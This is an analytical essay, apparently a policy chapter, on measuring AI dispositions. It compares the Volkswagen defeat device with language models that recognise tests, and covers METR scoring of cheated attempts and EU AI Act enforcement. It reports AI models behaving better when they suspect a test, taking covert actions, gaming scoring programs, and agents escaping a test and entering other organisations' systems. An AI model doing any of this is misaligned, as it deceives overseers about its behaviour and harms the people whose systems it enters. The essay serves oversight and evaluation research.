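In much of this work, language models wrote the questions, set the bands and interpreted the answers, and each step can introduce errors. To estimate roughly how such errors combine in tests of AI agents, Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, multiplies the validity of the task generation, the simulated users and the judging. If these stages lose 30%, 20% and 25% of the valid signal, at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42 of it remains. Caban presents this as a heuristic that assumes independent errors. The product has no exact meaning, because the three figures come from different kinds of statistics, but a good judge evidently cannot make up for questions that measure the wrong thing.

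Random errors in the bands would largely cancel out over 350 questions, but systematic errors would not. If GPT-4.1 places every band one level too high, every model's estimated position also moves up one level. The ranking of the models stays the same, but a threshold rule would give the wrong result for any model within one level of the limit. The published standard errors don't account for this risk, because the formula treats the bands as known.

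Caban warns that the calculation is too optimistic when models from one provider handle every stage, because they may share biases. In the February experiment, GPT-4.1 set the bands and identified the chosen options, and OpenAI models also wrote and rated the items in the October battery.

Some of the judges have passed human checks. Taubenfeld and colleagues reviewed 100 of their judge's decisions and agreed with all of them, which is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. Yang and colleagues compared GPT-5.4 with four human raters on 200 responses. Its score matched the human median exactly for 64% of the responses and was within one level of it for 98.5%. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was 0.905.

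Caban proposes a minimum of 0.80 for chance-corrected agreement when a score decides deployment or compliance, and finds no such statistic in 26 of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give no figure for agreement between GPT-4.1 and people in either of its roles. An auditor could produce such a figure fairly cheaply by having several people set the bands for a few hundred questions.

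### Prompted and trained dispositions

Researchers used prompts because they needed models with known differences, just as a laboratory checks a breath device against samples of known concentration. But a model prompted to be strongly risk-averse can apply that instruction to each question, while a disposition from training may be less uniform. A model might be cautious about medicine and reckless with money, or become more reckless as a conversation goes on, and a single θ would average over these differences.

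Taubenfeld's and Yang's teams tested models without assigned personas, so their results reflect what training produced. But nobody knew the models' true dispositions beforehand, so the results can't show how accurately the method measures them.

In a better test, researchers would train several copies of one model towards different degrees of risk aversion, using material unlike the test questions. They could then remove all prompts about risk and check whether the estimated positions put the copies in the right order and predicted how they handled a long task, such as managing a simulated budget. The copies would also have to be unable to tell the budget task from real use, since a model that notices a test may behave differently.

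## Tests that the tested system can recognise: diesel cars and language models

A test is useful to a regulator only if the tested system behaves much the same when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen's American diesel cars from model years 2009 to 2016 behaved differently, because their software ran the pollution controls fully only when it detected the official emissions test. Language models can often tell a test from real use too, and they may have learned to do so without anyone intending it.

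### The laboratory driving cycle

For decades, regulators in the United States and Europe approved new cars based on a laboratory test. The car's wheels turn on a set of rollers, called a chassis dynamometer, while the car stays in place and a driver follows a fixed schedule of speeds. The American city schedule, FTP-75, lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles at an average of 21.2 miles per hour, according to *How They Did It*, a 2017 analysis by Contag, Li and colleagues of software used to cheat the tests. The rules also fix the laboratory temperature and the condition of the car at the start.

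Regulators published the test procedure, including the required speed at every second, so that any independent laboratory could repeat the test and every carmaker would face the same test. A threshold rule needs that consistency. But a carmaker that knows the speed schedule can also program a car to detect when it is being driven to that schedule.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the company's engineers began designing a new diesel engine for the American market in 2006. They realised that they could not meet the stricter limit on nitrogen oxides (NOx), harmful gases that diesel engines produce, and still attract enough buyers, so they decided to cheat. Feeding some of the exhaust back into the engine reduces NOx but creates more soot, which wears out the soot filter. The filter had to last 120,000 miles, and New York's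 attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's would have lasted only 50,000 in normal use.

### How the software worked

When the engine started under ordinary conditions, the software began in test mode. It then compared the distance the car had travelled over time with upper and lower limits set around known test cycles. A driver who joins a motorway at 65 miles per hour covers 5.4 miles in five minutes, whereas a car moving at the average speed of FTP-75, a city cycle, covers 1.8. The motorway trip soon falls outside the limits for the city cycle, though it may stay within those for a highway cycle a little longer. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every stored cycle, of which there were up to seven in the versions that Contag and colleagues examined, the software switched to normal mode and reduced the pollution controls.

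The software did not have to detect tests very accurately. If it mistook an ordinary trip for a test, the car ran cleaner than Volkswagen intended for a while. Mistaking a test for an ordinary trip could have made the car fail, so the engineers set the software to assume a test was under way until the evidence ruled that out.

Around 2012 some of the cars developed hardware failures, which the engineers blamed on the strain of running in the clean mode. In 2014 they reversed the default, so that the car started in its dirty mode and switched to the clean one when it detected a test. They also added a check on the angle of the steering wheel to make the detection more reliable. The company told regulators that the update was meant to improve durability and emissions.

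Other carmakers used simpler methods. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors sold Cadillacs whose engines ran differently and polluted more when the air conditioning was on, and the official test was always run with it off. Contag and colleagues also found that the Fiat 500X cleaned its NOx trap less often after the engine had been running for 26 minutes and 40 seconds, which is longer than the European laboratory cycle of about 20 minutes. Fiat Chrysler had denied that its diesel cars could detect a test. A timer does not detect one, but it has a similar effect on the measurement.

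### The road study

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, paid engineers at West Virginia University to test three diesel cars on the road. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reports the results. The engineers fitted each car with a portable instrument that analyses exhaust during driving, and drove the car on up to five routes in California. The routes included a highway, a mountain road and the centres of three cities. One car also made a round trip of nearly 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle. California's regulator tested two of the cars in its certification laboratory.

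| Car | NOx in the laboratory (limit 0.043 g/km) | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 |
| B | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 |
| C | not tested | about 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road |

Car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx per kilometre on the road as in the laboratory. Error in the portable instrument could not explain the gap, because its NOx totals differed from those of the laboratory's equipment by less than 20% when the engineers ran both on car B. Cold engines could not explain it either, because the road tests began with the engine and pollution controls already warm, which normally lowers emissions. None of the cars showed a fault code.

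Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating, and their results alone would not have justified it. Hills, traffic and hard acceleration all raise emissions, and West Virginia University (2017) quotes Daniel Carder, one of the engineers, as saying that a difference of three to four times between road and laboratory would not have surprised him. Car C exceeded the limit tenfold on the mountain road, but Car B met it on flat stretches of highway under cruise control. Thompson and colleagues thought Car B's catalyst might be too small, or that its maker might be saving on the fluid that neutralises NOx. They also warned against generalising from three cars.

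The report did not name the makers, but the university later confirmed that cars A and B were Volkswagens, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Regulators spent more than 18 months asking the company increasingly specific questions and testing cars themselves, while its employees blamed innocent technical problems. On 18 September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a notice of violation alleging that the cars contained a "defeat device" and, on the road, emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty and pay $4.3 billion over about 590,000 cars.

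The United States had no limit on a car's emissions on the road, so the EPA could not have treated the road results as a violation of such a limit. But American law already banned defeat devices, which it defines, with some exceptions, as equipment that makes emission controls less effective in conditions a driver can reasonably expect to meet. Enforcing the ban required evidence that the car's emission controls worked differently during the official test, but it did not require a validated road test. The road study gave investigators a reason to look for that evidence.

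### Europe's on-road test and its margin

The European Commission had known for years that NOx emissions from diesel cars were a problem. According to *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016), emissions of other regulated pollutants had fallen substantially, but NOx emissions from diesel engines had not. The Commission set up a working group on a road test in January 2011, more than four years before the EPA's notice, and published feasibility studies in 2011 and 2013.

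From January 2016, new types of diesel car had to take the road test, at first only for monitoring, as ICCT (2016) describes. The legal limit on the road is the laboratory limit multiplied by a conformity factor:

Road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit

The laboratory limit for diesel cars is 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre. The first factor, 2.1, applied to new types from September 2017 and allowed 168 mg/km, mainly to give carmakers time to adapt. According to the campaign group Transport & Environment, the next factor, which the European Commission had planned as 1.5, was 1.43 from January 2020 for new types and from January 2021 for all new cars, which allows 114 mg/km. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) justifies the remaining margin by the extra measurement error of portable instruments.

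British prosecutors traditionally left a margin above the breath-alcohol limit for similar reasons. The European margin also shrinks as the instruments improve. The rules provide for an annual review, and the August 2022 revision lowered the NOx factor again, according to DieselNet's *EU*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* describes a review of the instruments that drew on more than 550 tests and concluded that the margin could be reduced further.

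The Commission credits the road test with a major fall in emissions from new types of car, and *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), from its Joint Research Centre, calls the test a "game-changer" for NOx. Both bodies helped to make the policy they are judging. Still, a manufacturer has much less to gain from designing a car to recognise the laboratory when the car must meet a limit on ordinary roads.

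### Language models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) measured it using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Some came from public benchmarks, and others from real conversations or from agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools). Several models and a group of people judged whether each came from a test.

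Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the people scored 0.92 on the accuracy index used for the polygraph, where guessing scores 0.5. Both models and people identified tests more accurately among agent tasks than among chats. The models were also far better than chance at identifying a test's purpose. This ability may matter more to an auditor, because a model that recognises an honesty test could behave more honestly until the test ends.

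However, the experiment asked the models directly. A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so during an ordinary task, and one that does may not behave differently. The models are also more than a year old, so the lead people had in 2025 may have disappeared.

There is some evidence that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examines covert actions such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user. It reports causal evidence that models act covertly less often when they think they are being tested than when they do not. A low rate of covert action in a test could therefore be partly due to the model recognising the test.

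In a training run that OpenAI and Apollo examined, evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such a rise has no obvious benefit for a developer and makes its own tests harder to interpret. Rates like these are uncertain because researchers usually detect awareness by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. A model may recognise a test without writing that down, or mention the possibility of a test without acting on it.

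Developers now discuss the problem in their system cards, which report a model's test results. In an experiment described in the 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic weakened the internal signals that seemed to represent the idea of being tested, and some kinds of bad behaviour then became more frequent. The card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, reported that Apollo had found no flagrant misbehaviour in early versions, but that the model often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international group of experts, also states that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

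### What recognition does to a score

Even imperfect recognition can distort a result. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of conversations when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 80% of real tests and, wrongly, in 30% of ordinary conversations, which is about what an accuracy index of 0.83 allows. The rates of misbehaviour are then:

- in tests, 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 10% = 2.8%
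- in ordinary use, 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 10% = 7.3%

The test understates the problem by a factor of 2.6. More questions would only make the estimate of 2.8% more precise.

The distortion also makes comparisons between models misleading. A second model might have the same two rates of misbehaviour but recognise 95% of tests and wrongly suspect a test in only 5% of ordinary conversations. It would misbehave in about 1.5% of tests and 9.6% of ordinary conversations. A regulator who ranked the two models by their test results would prefer the one that behaves worse in ordinary use. As models get better at telling tests from ordinary conversations, their scores could improve while their behaviour in use gets worse.

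A model that treats unclear cases as tests would produce a smaller error, because it would also behave well in much of its ordinary use, as the first version of Volkswagen's software did.

### A score that depends on how testers count cheating

A system can also defeat a test by exploiting its scoring. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI systems handle long tasks, reports a time horizon for each model. This is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. In June 2026, METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counted attempts in which the model cheated.

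Suppose a model attempts tasks of a certain length 100 times. It succeeds honestly in 40 attempts, fails in 30 and cheats in 30, for instance by getting the scoring program to accept work the model has not done. The success rate is 40% if the cheated attempts count as failures, 70% if they count as successes, and 57% (40 out of 70) if the tester discards them. The time horizon is the task length at which success falls to 50%, so these tasks are too long for the model under the first scoring method but within its reach under the other two.

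The right count depends on what the user of the score wants to know. A company that needs the work done should count cheating as failure. Discarding the cheated attempts comes closer to measuring what the model can do without cheating, but it assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on the rest, whereas models may cheat mostly on tasks they can't do. METR did not regard the figures as robust. But if a law set a threshold at 40 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would be below it on one figure and above it on the other two, so the legislature would have to specify how to count cheating.

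### From written code to learned behaviour

Volkswagen's engineers wrote code that explicitly compared the car's journey with stored test cycles, and an investigator could look for that code. Contag and colleagues built a program that searched 926 versions of engine software and flagged 406 as containing a possible defeat device. The search was far quicker than testing the cars on rollers, but it looked for only one type of device, so it could not have found Fiat's timer.

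Nobody can search a language model in that way, because whatever it has learned about tests is spread across billions of parameters rather than written in a labelled block of code. In experiments like Anthropic's on Sonnet 4.5, researchers try to locate the relevant signals, but they cannot yet be sure they have found all of them.

A ban on defeat devices for AI could punish a developer that deliberately trained a model to behave better in tests, but it would be much harder to apply to one that had not intended this and might not know of it. The American definition of a defeat device depends on what the equipment does in normal use, so a similar rule for AI could also depend on effect rather than intent. The developer might then have a duty to look for gaps between a model's behaviour in tests and in use, and to report and reduce any it found.

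### Which remedies carry over

A more realistic test gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. Auditors can build tests from real requests, which include typing errors and irrelevant details that artificial ones often lack. Testing a car on the road is almost identical to ordinary use, but some situations are hard to make realistic for a model, because an auditor can't wait for a real emergency or let an agent spend a customer's money. A realistic scenario also loses some of its value once descriptions of it enter later models' training data.

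A developer can avoid having to imitate real use by sampling real conversations, as Anthropic did when it compared Claude's behaviour between languages. But the conversations are private, and any harmful behaviour found may already have hurt the people in them. Detecting rare behaviour also requires large samples. An auditor would have to examine about 30,000 conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens once in 10,000.

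The portable instrument measured the same gas as the laboratory equipment and could be checked against it. When an auditor compares a chatbot's tests with its real conversations, people or LLM judges usually have to decide what counts as misbehaviour in both. They may judge tidy test conversations differently from messy real ones, so part of any apparent gap in behaviour between the two could come from the judging.

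Regulators might still copy the conformity factor by limiting the ratio of misbehaviour in real use to misbehaviour in tests. When misbehaviour is rare, that ratio would be very uncertain. If an auditor finds 3 bad responses in 1,000 test conversations and 12 in 1,000 real ones, the ratio is 4, but its 95% confidence interval is about 1.1 to 14. Europe was able to set a factor of 1.43 because hundreds of tests had shown how large the errors of portable instruments were. Nobody has comparable data for chatbots, so for now a large ratio would be better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of a violation.

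Unannounced tests would help with only part of the problem. A week after its notice to Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would screen cars for defeat devices with additional tests, so carmakers could no longer program a car for one known schedule. Similarly, an auditor who keeps test questions secret can stop a developer from training a model on them, and one who buys access as an ordinary customer can check that the public gets the same model as the regulator. But the model may still recognise a secret test once it begins, so the test also has to be realistic. Rules that require testing before release, such as the European Union's for the most capable general-purpose models, also need some check on behaviour afterwards.

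### Whether every measure decays

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that people who know how they are assessed start to aim for the measure rather than what it represents. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, 2026) argues that every measure used to oversee AI will become less reliable in this way. It compares AI developers with Volkswagen and adds that a model can adapt to a test without anyone instructing it to.

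Under one proposal, every major evaluation framework would carry a sunset clause, and benchmarks would become invalid unless someone periodically revalidated them. Regulators would use several measures instead of one overall score, and several evaluators with different incentives. A standing body would look for signs that a measure was losing validity, such as sudden near-perfect scores or test results that improve while performance in actual use does not.

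The history of the NOx test supports much of this. Transport & Environment published a report on "cycle beating" in 1998, but Europe did not enforce a road limit until 2017. Periodically comparing laboratory and road results could have exposed the gap much earlier, since the West Virginia engineers needed to test only three cars to find it. Their study also supports the call for evaluators with different incentives, because it came from a university and a non-profit group, neither of which had approved the cars.

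But not every measure decays. The same public, predictable laboratory cycle also tested for carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel. On the road, all three cars stayed well below the carbon monoxide limit and mostly met the limit for unburnt fuel. The Commission also found that pollutants other than diesel NOx had fallen. Carmakers could have cheated on any of these limits because the test was predictable, but they had more reason to cheat on NOx, because meeting that limit conflicted with durability, fuel economy and price. Regulators with few staff should therefore start by revalidating the measures that developers lose most by meeting honestly. For instance, a developer may lose users if its chatbot stops flattering them, so regulators should check sycophancy tests often.

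Gasser and colleagues also overstate how quickly models adapt when they write that AI models learn during an evaluation and that their performance changes immediately. A model can respond to clues within a conversation, but an ordinary test does not alter the model itself. Lasting adaptation requires further training on the test or similar material, or a developer who chooses between versions by their scores. Regulators can therefore slow the decay in tests' validity by keeping some tests out of developers' hands.

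An expiry date has its own risks. If the NOx limit had lapsed when doubts about the laboratory test arose, carmakers would have faced no limit while officials spent years developing the road test. Companies that disliked a measure would also have a reason to obstruct its renewal. Europe instead kept the limit of 80 mg/km in force, added the road test and revised the margin as evidence came in. A rule for AI could similarly make the duty to test permanent and let only the approval of a particular test expire. Developers could not rely on an expired benchmark as proof of good behaviour and would have to justify another. It would be better to revalidate tests at each major release than on a fixed date, because a test that worked on one model may fail on a successor that recognises it.

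## The European Union's duty to test general-purpose AI models

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to test their most capable models for dangerous abilities and tendencies, but it does not specify a test or a score. The duty applies to general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, if they pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm linked to the most advanced capabilities. Article 55 requires developers to evaluate each of these models, including by trying to provoke harmful behaviour. They must also reduce the risks they find, protect the model against cyberattack and report serious incidents.

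Independent experts drafted a code of practice that contains the details. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out the part on safety and security in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence that a company has complied with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have signed, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

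### Training compute as a substitute for a measure of capability

The Act ties systemic risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. There is no agreed measure of such capabilities, so the Act relies on the amount of calculation used in training. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A common approximation is

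C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. With 70 billion parameters and the same data, the figure is 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and an official can check it against records of the chips used and how long they ran. A model cannot lower it by behaving differently in a test. In 2025 the European Commission took the preliminary view that compute was "an imperfect proxy" but the best metric for legal certainty, according to Mondaq's *Commission Seek AI Guideline Guidance*. The Commission was then discussing a lower threshold, the one for deciding which models count as general-purpose.

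The number of operations does not reflect the quality of the data, the efficiency of the design or how much calculation the model does when it answers. A developer with better methods can therefore build a model below the threshold that is as capable as one above it. As computing gets cheaper, more models that are far from the most advanced will also cross the threshold. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter warned that the threshold might soon stop identifying the right models. They had assumed the duties would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

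These errors matter less because crossing the threshold leads to a duty to test rather than a ban. A developer may argue that its model is an exception, much as a driver in Indiana in 1939 could contest the presumption that he was drunk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which helps it avoid the more serious error of missing a dangerous one. But officials cannot learn about a model's dispositions from its training compute, since one model might manipulate its users far more than another trained with the same amount.

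### The ten propensities

The Code asks companies to consider ten propensities when they look for systemic risks. Five concern what a model does to people: misalignment with human intent, misalignment with human values, using its capabilities harmfully (for instance to deceive), producing misinformation, and discriminatory bias. The other five are unreliable performance, lawlessness, power-seeking or harmful resistance to having its goals changed, collusion with other AI systems, and conflict or poor coordination with them.

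Some of these are closer to being measurable than others. Samwald and colleagues define lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard to the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, or to the interests the law protects. A tester could build scenarios from this definition, though lawyers would disagree about some of the answers. The Code's glossary does not define power-seeking. It is still what Wallach and colleagues call a background concept, so each company has to decide what would count as an instance.

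The list gives ten possible sources of risk, but a company does not have to test for each one. Every signatory must assess four specific risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each of these, the company must define measurable tiers of risk and decide in advance which safeguards each tier requires. It must define the tiers by capabilities and may add propensities. A company could therefore base its tiers for loss of control on how long a model can work unsupervised, without setting any limit on how often the model ignores an instruction to stop.

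This is sensible as long as models are weak, because a model that cannot do serious damage is safe whatever its dispositions. Once a model can do serious damage, the argument that it is safe has to rest on safeguards and on what the model tends to do. The company then needs a good measure of dispositions, and the available ones are poor.

The tiers work like a threshold rule that the regulated company writes for itself. The company must justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, and may release a model only if the company finds the risks acceptable by its own criteria. It must also leave a safety margin that allows for measurement problems, such as tests that fail to reveal everything the model can do. The Code does not specify how large the margin must be, and for most dispositions nobody knows how large an error it would have to cover.

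### What the Code requires of an evaluation

An evaluation must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues define internal validity as results that are as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting. A company might show this with large samples, repeated runs under different conditions, or measures of agreement between the people who label the answers. External validity means the results can serve as a proxy for the model's behaviour outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

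This standard could exclude some bad instruments. For example, a company that relied on Contreras's questionnaire for language models could show that its results were reproducible but would struggle to show that they had external validity.

Construct validity is not one of the three requirements. Suppose a company tests for manipulation by counting the lies a model tells in a negotiation game. The count might be reproducible and predict lying in real negotiations, but the test would miss a chatbot that manipulates lonely users through flattery. A regulator could object that the test does not cover the kind of manipulation in the company's own risk scenarios, but the Code contains no explicit requirement that the regulator could cite.

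The Code also leaves out minimum figures. For agreement between labellers, it suggests reporting a number but, unlike Caban, sets no minimum. This lets methods improve without a new code, and a single minimum would not suit every test, but it also means companies cannot know beforehand whether their evidence is good enough.

Before release, the company sends the AI Office a report with all relevant evaluation results, the scoring methods and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each evaluation. If the scoring is wrong for 10% of answers, five samples have only a 41% chance of including an error. An official would need 29 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing one. Five samples are therefore useful mainly for showing what the test looks like, but the AI Office can ask for more.

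Qualified outside evaluators must normally test the model too. The company can skip this if it cannot find any, or if the model is at least as safe as an earlier one that has already gone through the process. To qualify for this second exemption, the new model must not score higher than the earlier one on a set of quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. Benchmark scores thus directly affect what a company must do, although Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks often fail to distinguish one capability from another. The company must also know of no difference in propensities that would materially raise the risk, but it may be unaware of such a difference because it has no good way to measure propensities.

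### Who decides whether the testing was good enough

The company makes the first judgement, and much of the standard depends on other developers. The Code defines "best practice" as the methods that developers of these models accept as the best, and "state of the art" as research, governance and technology that go beyond best practice. The American guidelines on hiring tests also follow professional opinion, but the profession is psychology, and employers do not set its standards.

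The AI Office can then challenge the company's judgement. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents, access models to run its own evaluations, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). A scientific panel of 60 experts advises the Commission. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff just before the powers took effect.

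The Decoder reported in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* that by May 2026 the Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model without obtaining access, while the British AI Security Institute had already tested it. The Commission can now test a model without the company's invitation. But if it fines a company based on its own test, it will have to defend that test against the company's experts.

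### The first requests for information

So far the Commission has mostly requested information. It sent its first requests on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to Borak (2026) in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. One set of requests covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release, and the other covered copyright and training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

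It is unclear whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq describes such requests as legally binding, but the Commission titled these "Simple request for information". Under the Act's rules for AI systems, which are separate from those for models, a company may ignore a simple request but risks a fine for a misleading answer.

The Commission's next requests concerned incidents during testing. In July, agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that Anthropic then reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three in which its models had entered other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies for information about the incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026)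 presented this as the first test of enforcement.

The companies could dispute whether the Act applies, because it generally exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official thought the Act does apply once a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market. At that stage the Commission had found no breach.

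On 6 November the European Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told journalists that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies did not always know what their agents were doing, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She added that a formal investigation was possible.

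None of these steps required a validated measure of a disposition. Officials can ask whether a company hired outside evaluators, or how many times its agents broke into someone else's computers, without scoring the agents for lawlessness. The main legal dispute is over which situations the Act covers, much as New York City's law on hiring tools ran into difficulty over which employers had to have an audit.

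### The bodies trying to agree on measures

Article 15 of the Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, to be appropriately accurate and robust. It also tells the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate, the development of benchmarks and measurement methodologies" for these properties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). The explanatory recital refers to EU laws on weighing machines and other measuring instruments and suggests working with metrology bodies (European Commission, *Recital 74*). But accuracy and robustness are much easier to define than power-seeking, and Article 15 does not apply to general-purpose models as such.

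The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing technical standards for high-risk systems. The JRC, the Commission's research centre, argued in 2024 that standards could help companies compete on equal terms. The standards for high-risk systems are late, which was one reason the EU postponed the duties for these systems, including those in Article 15, to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed and do not depend on the standards being ready. Companies may therefore have to comply before the standards are ready. The postponement supports Serapio-García's view that missing measures make a rule hard to apply.

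For general-purpose models, the Commission's researchers have published six studies of methods and benchmarks that could influence enforcement, according to MLex's *AI model developers see EU rules become clearer with scientific studies*. Under the Code, companies should also take account of relevant information from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies, if the AI Office has endorsed that information for this purpose.

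In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance, and in March 2026 it issued a report on monitoring AI after deployment. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) notes that the playbook for NIST's risk management framework explicitly includes construct validity and discusses the danger of using stand-ins for traits such as honesty. On this point the voluntary American guidance is more complete than the European Code.

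Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028, and its auditors will face the same lack of agreed measures. They can check fairly easily whether a developer ran the tests it promised and reported the results honestly, but a developer whose promises were vague could easily pass such an audit. To judge whether the tests show that a model is safe, an auditor would have to examine their validity, and two competent auditors could reach different conclusions. If auditors published their reasons, later auditors could at least start from the same objections.

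### Whether tests can predict later behaviour

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) objects that rules like these assume a kind of test that does not exist for AI. Regulators can use a crash test to predict the results of crashes nobody has staged, because the same physics applies to both. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that protects its passengers at 50 km/h should also protect them in a similar crash at 30. The paper argues that a test can support regulation only with such a causal theory, and that there is none for deep learning, the method behind current language models.

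Stanovsky and colleagues' main example is a talking toy that has to refuse dangerous requests. A regulator tests it with six requests. The three dangerous ones, such as "Can you help me build a bomb?", all contain the word "help", and the three safe ones do not. A toy that refuses every sentence with "help" gets a perfect score, but it would answer a child who asked for instructions for building a bomb without using that word. A longer test would rule out this shortcut, but perhaps not others that nobody has thought of. The researchers conclude that it is currently impossible to know whether a benchmark of any size indicates future behaviour.

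That conclusion is too strong. If an auditor draws 3,000 real requests at random and finds no dangerous answers, the rate of dangerous answers to requests of that kind is probably below 0.1%, because at a higher rate the chance of finding none would be under 5%. The calculation doesn't require knowing how the model works, just as the Grand Rapids study didn't need to explain how alcohol affects the brain. Drug trials also depend heavily on statistics, and Stanovsky and colleagues accept that approved drugs have unexplained side effects.

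The calculation stops being valid when the model or its use changes, and their argument is strongest in these cases. Children may start asking different questions, the developer may update the model, or someone may search for a request that gets past the safeguards. A rate of one in 10,000 among ordinary requests does not protect against an attacker who can find the one that works and repeat it. To predict behaviour in such cases, a regulator does need some understanding of why the model refuses.

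Stanovsky and colleagues would require human approval of decisions in high-risk uses and clear warnings to users in low-risk ones. Human approval limits the damage a model can do by itself, but the approval process also needs testing, because a tired official who approves every recommendation adds little protection.

Mukundan and colleagues take a less pessimistic approach, in which validity has to be shown separately for each claim and each use. They focus on the inferences AI systems make about people. Suppose a hiring system accurately predicts how long employees stay, and an employer takes a low prediction as a sign of laziness and rejects the applicant. The system's accuracy doesn't support the claim that the applicant is lazy or the claim that they should be rejected.

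They also show why more data of the same kind may not help. If *o* is what people can observe and *z* is a hidden trait, then

p(o, z) = p(o) × q(z | o)

where q describes how the trait relates to the observations. Without further assumptions, any choice of q fits the observations equally well. The same reasoning applies to tests of models. A 98% score for honesty fits a model that is honest, and it also fits one that has recognised the test, so the tester needs a different kind of evidence to tell them apart.

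Under one proposal, an institution would write a "Validity Case" for each consequential claim, giving the evidence, its limits and what will happen if the evidence fails. An AI company that had tested only short conversations with adults could claim only that its model rarely manipulated adults in such conversations. The Code already requires a company to explain why it considers the overall risk acceptable and under what conditions that explanation would no longer hold. The AI Office could ask for the same kind of explanation for each important test.

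### Building measures from the evidence companies submit

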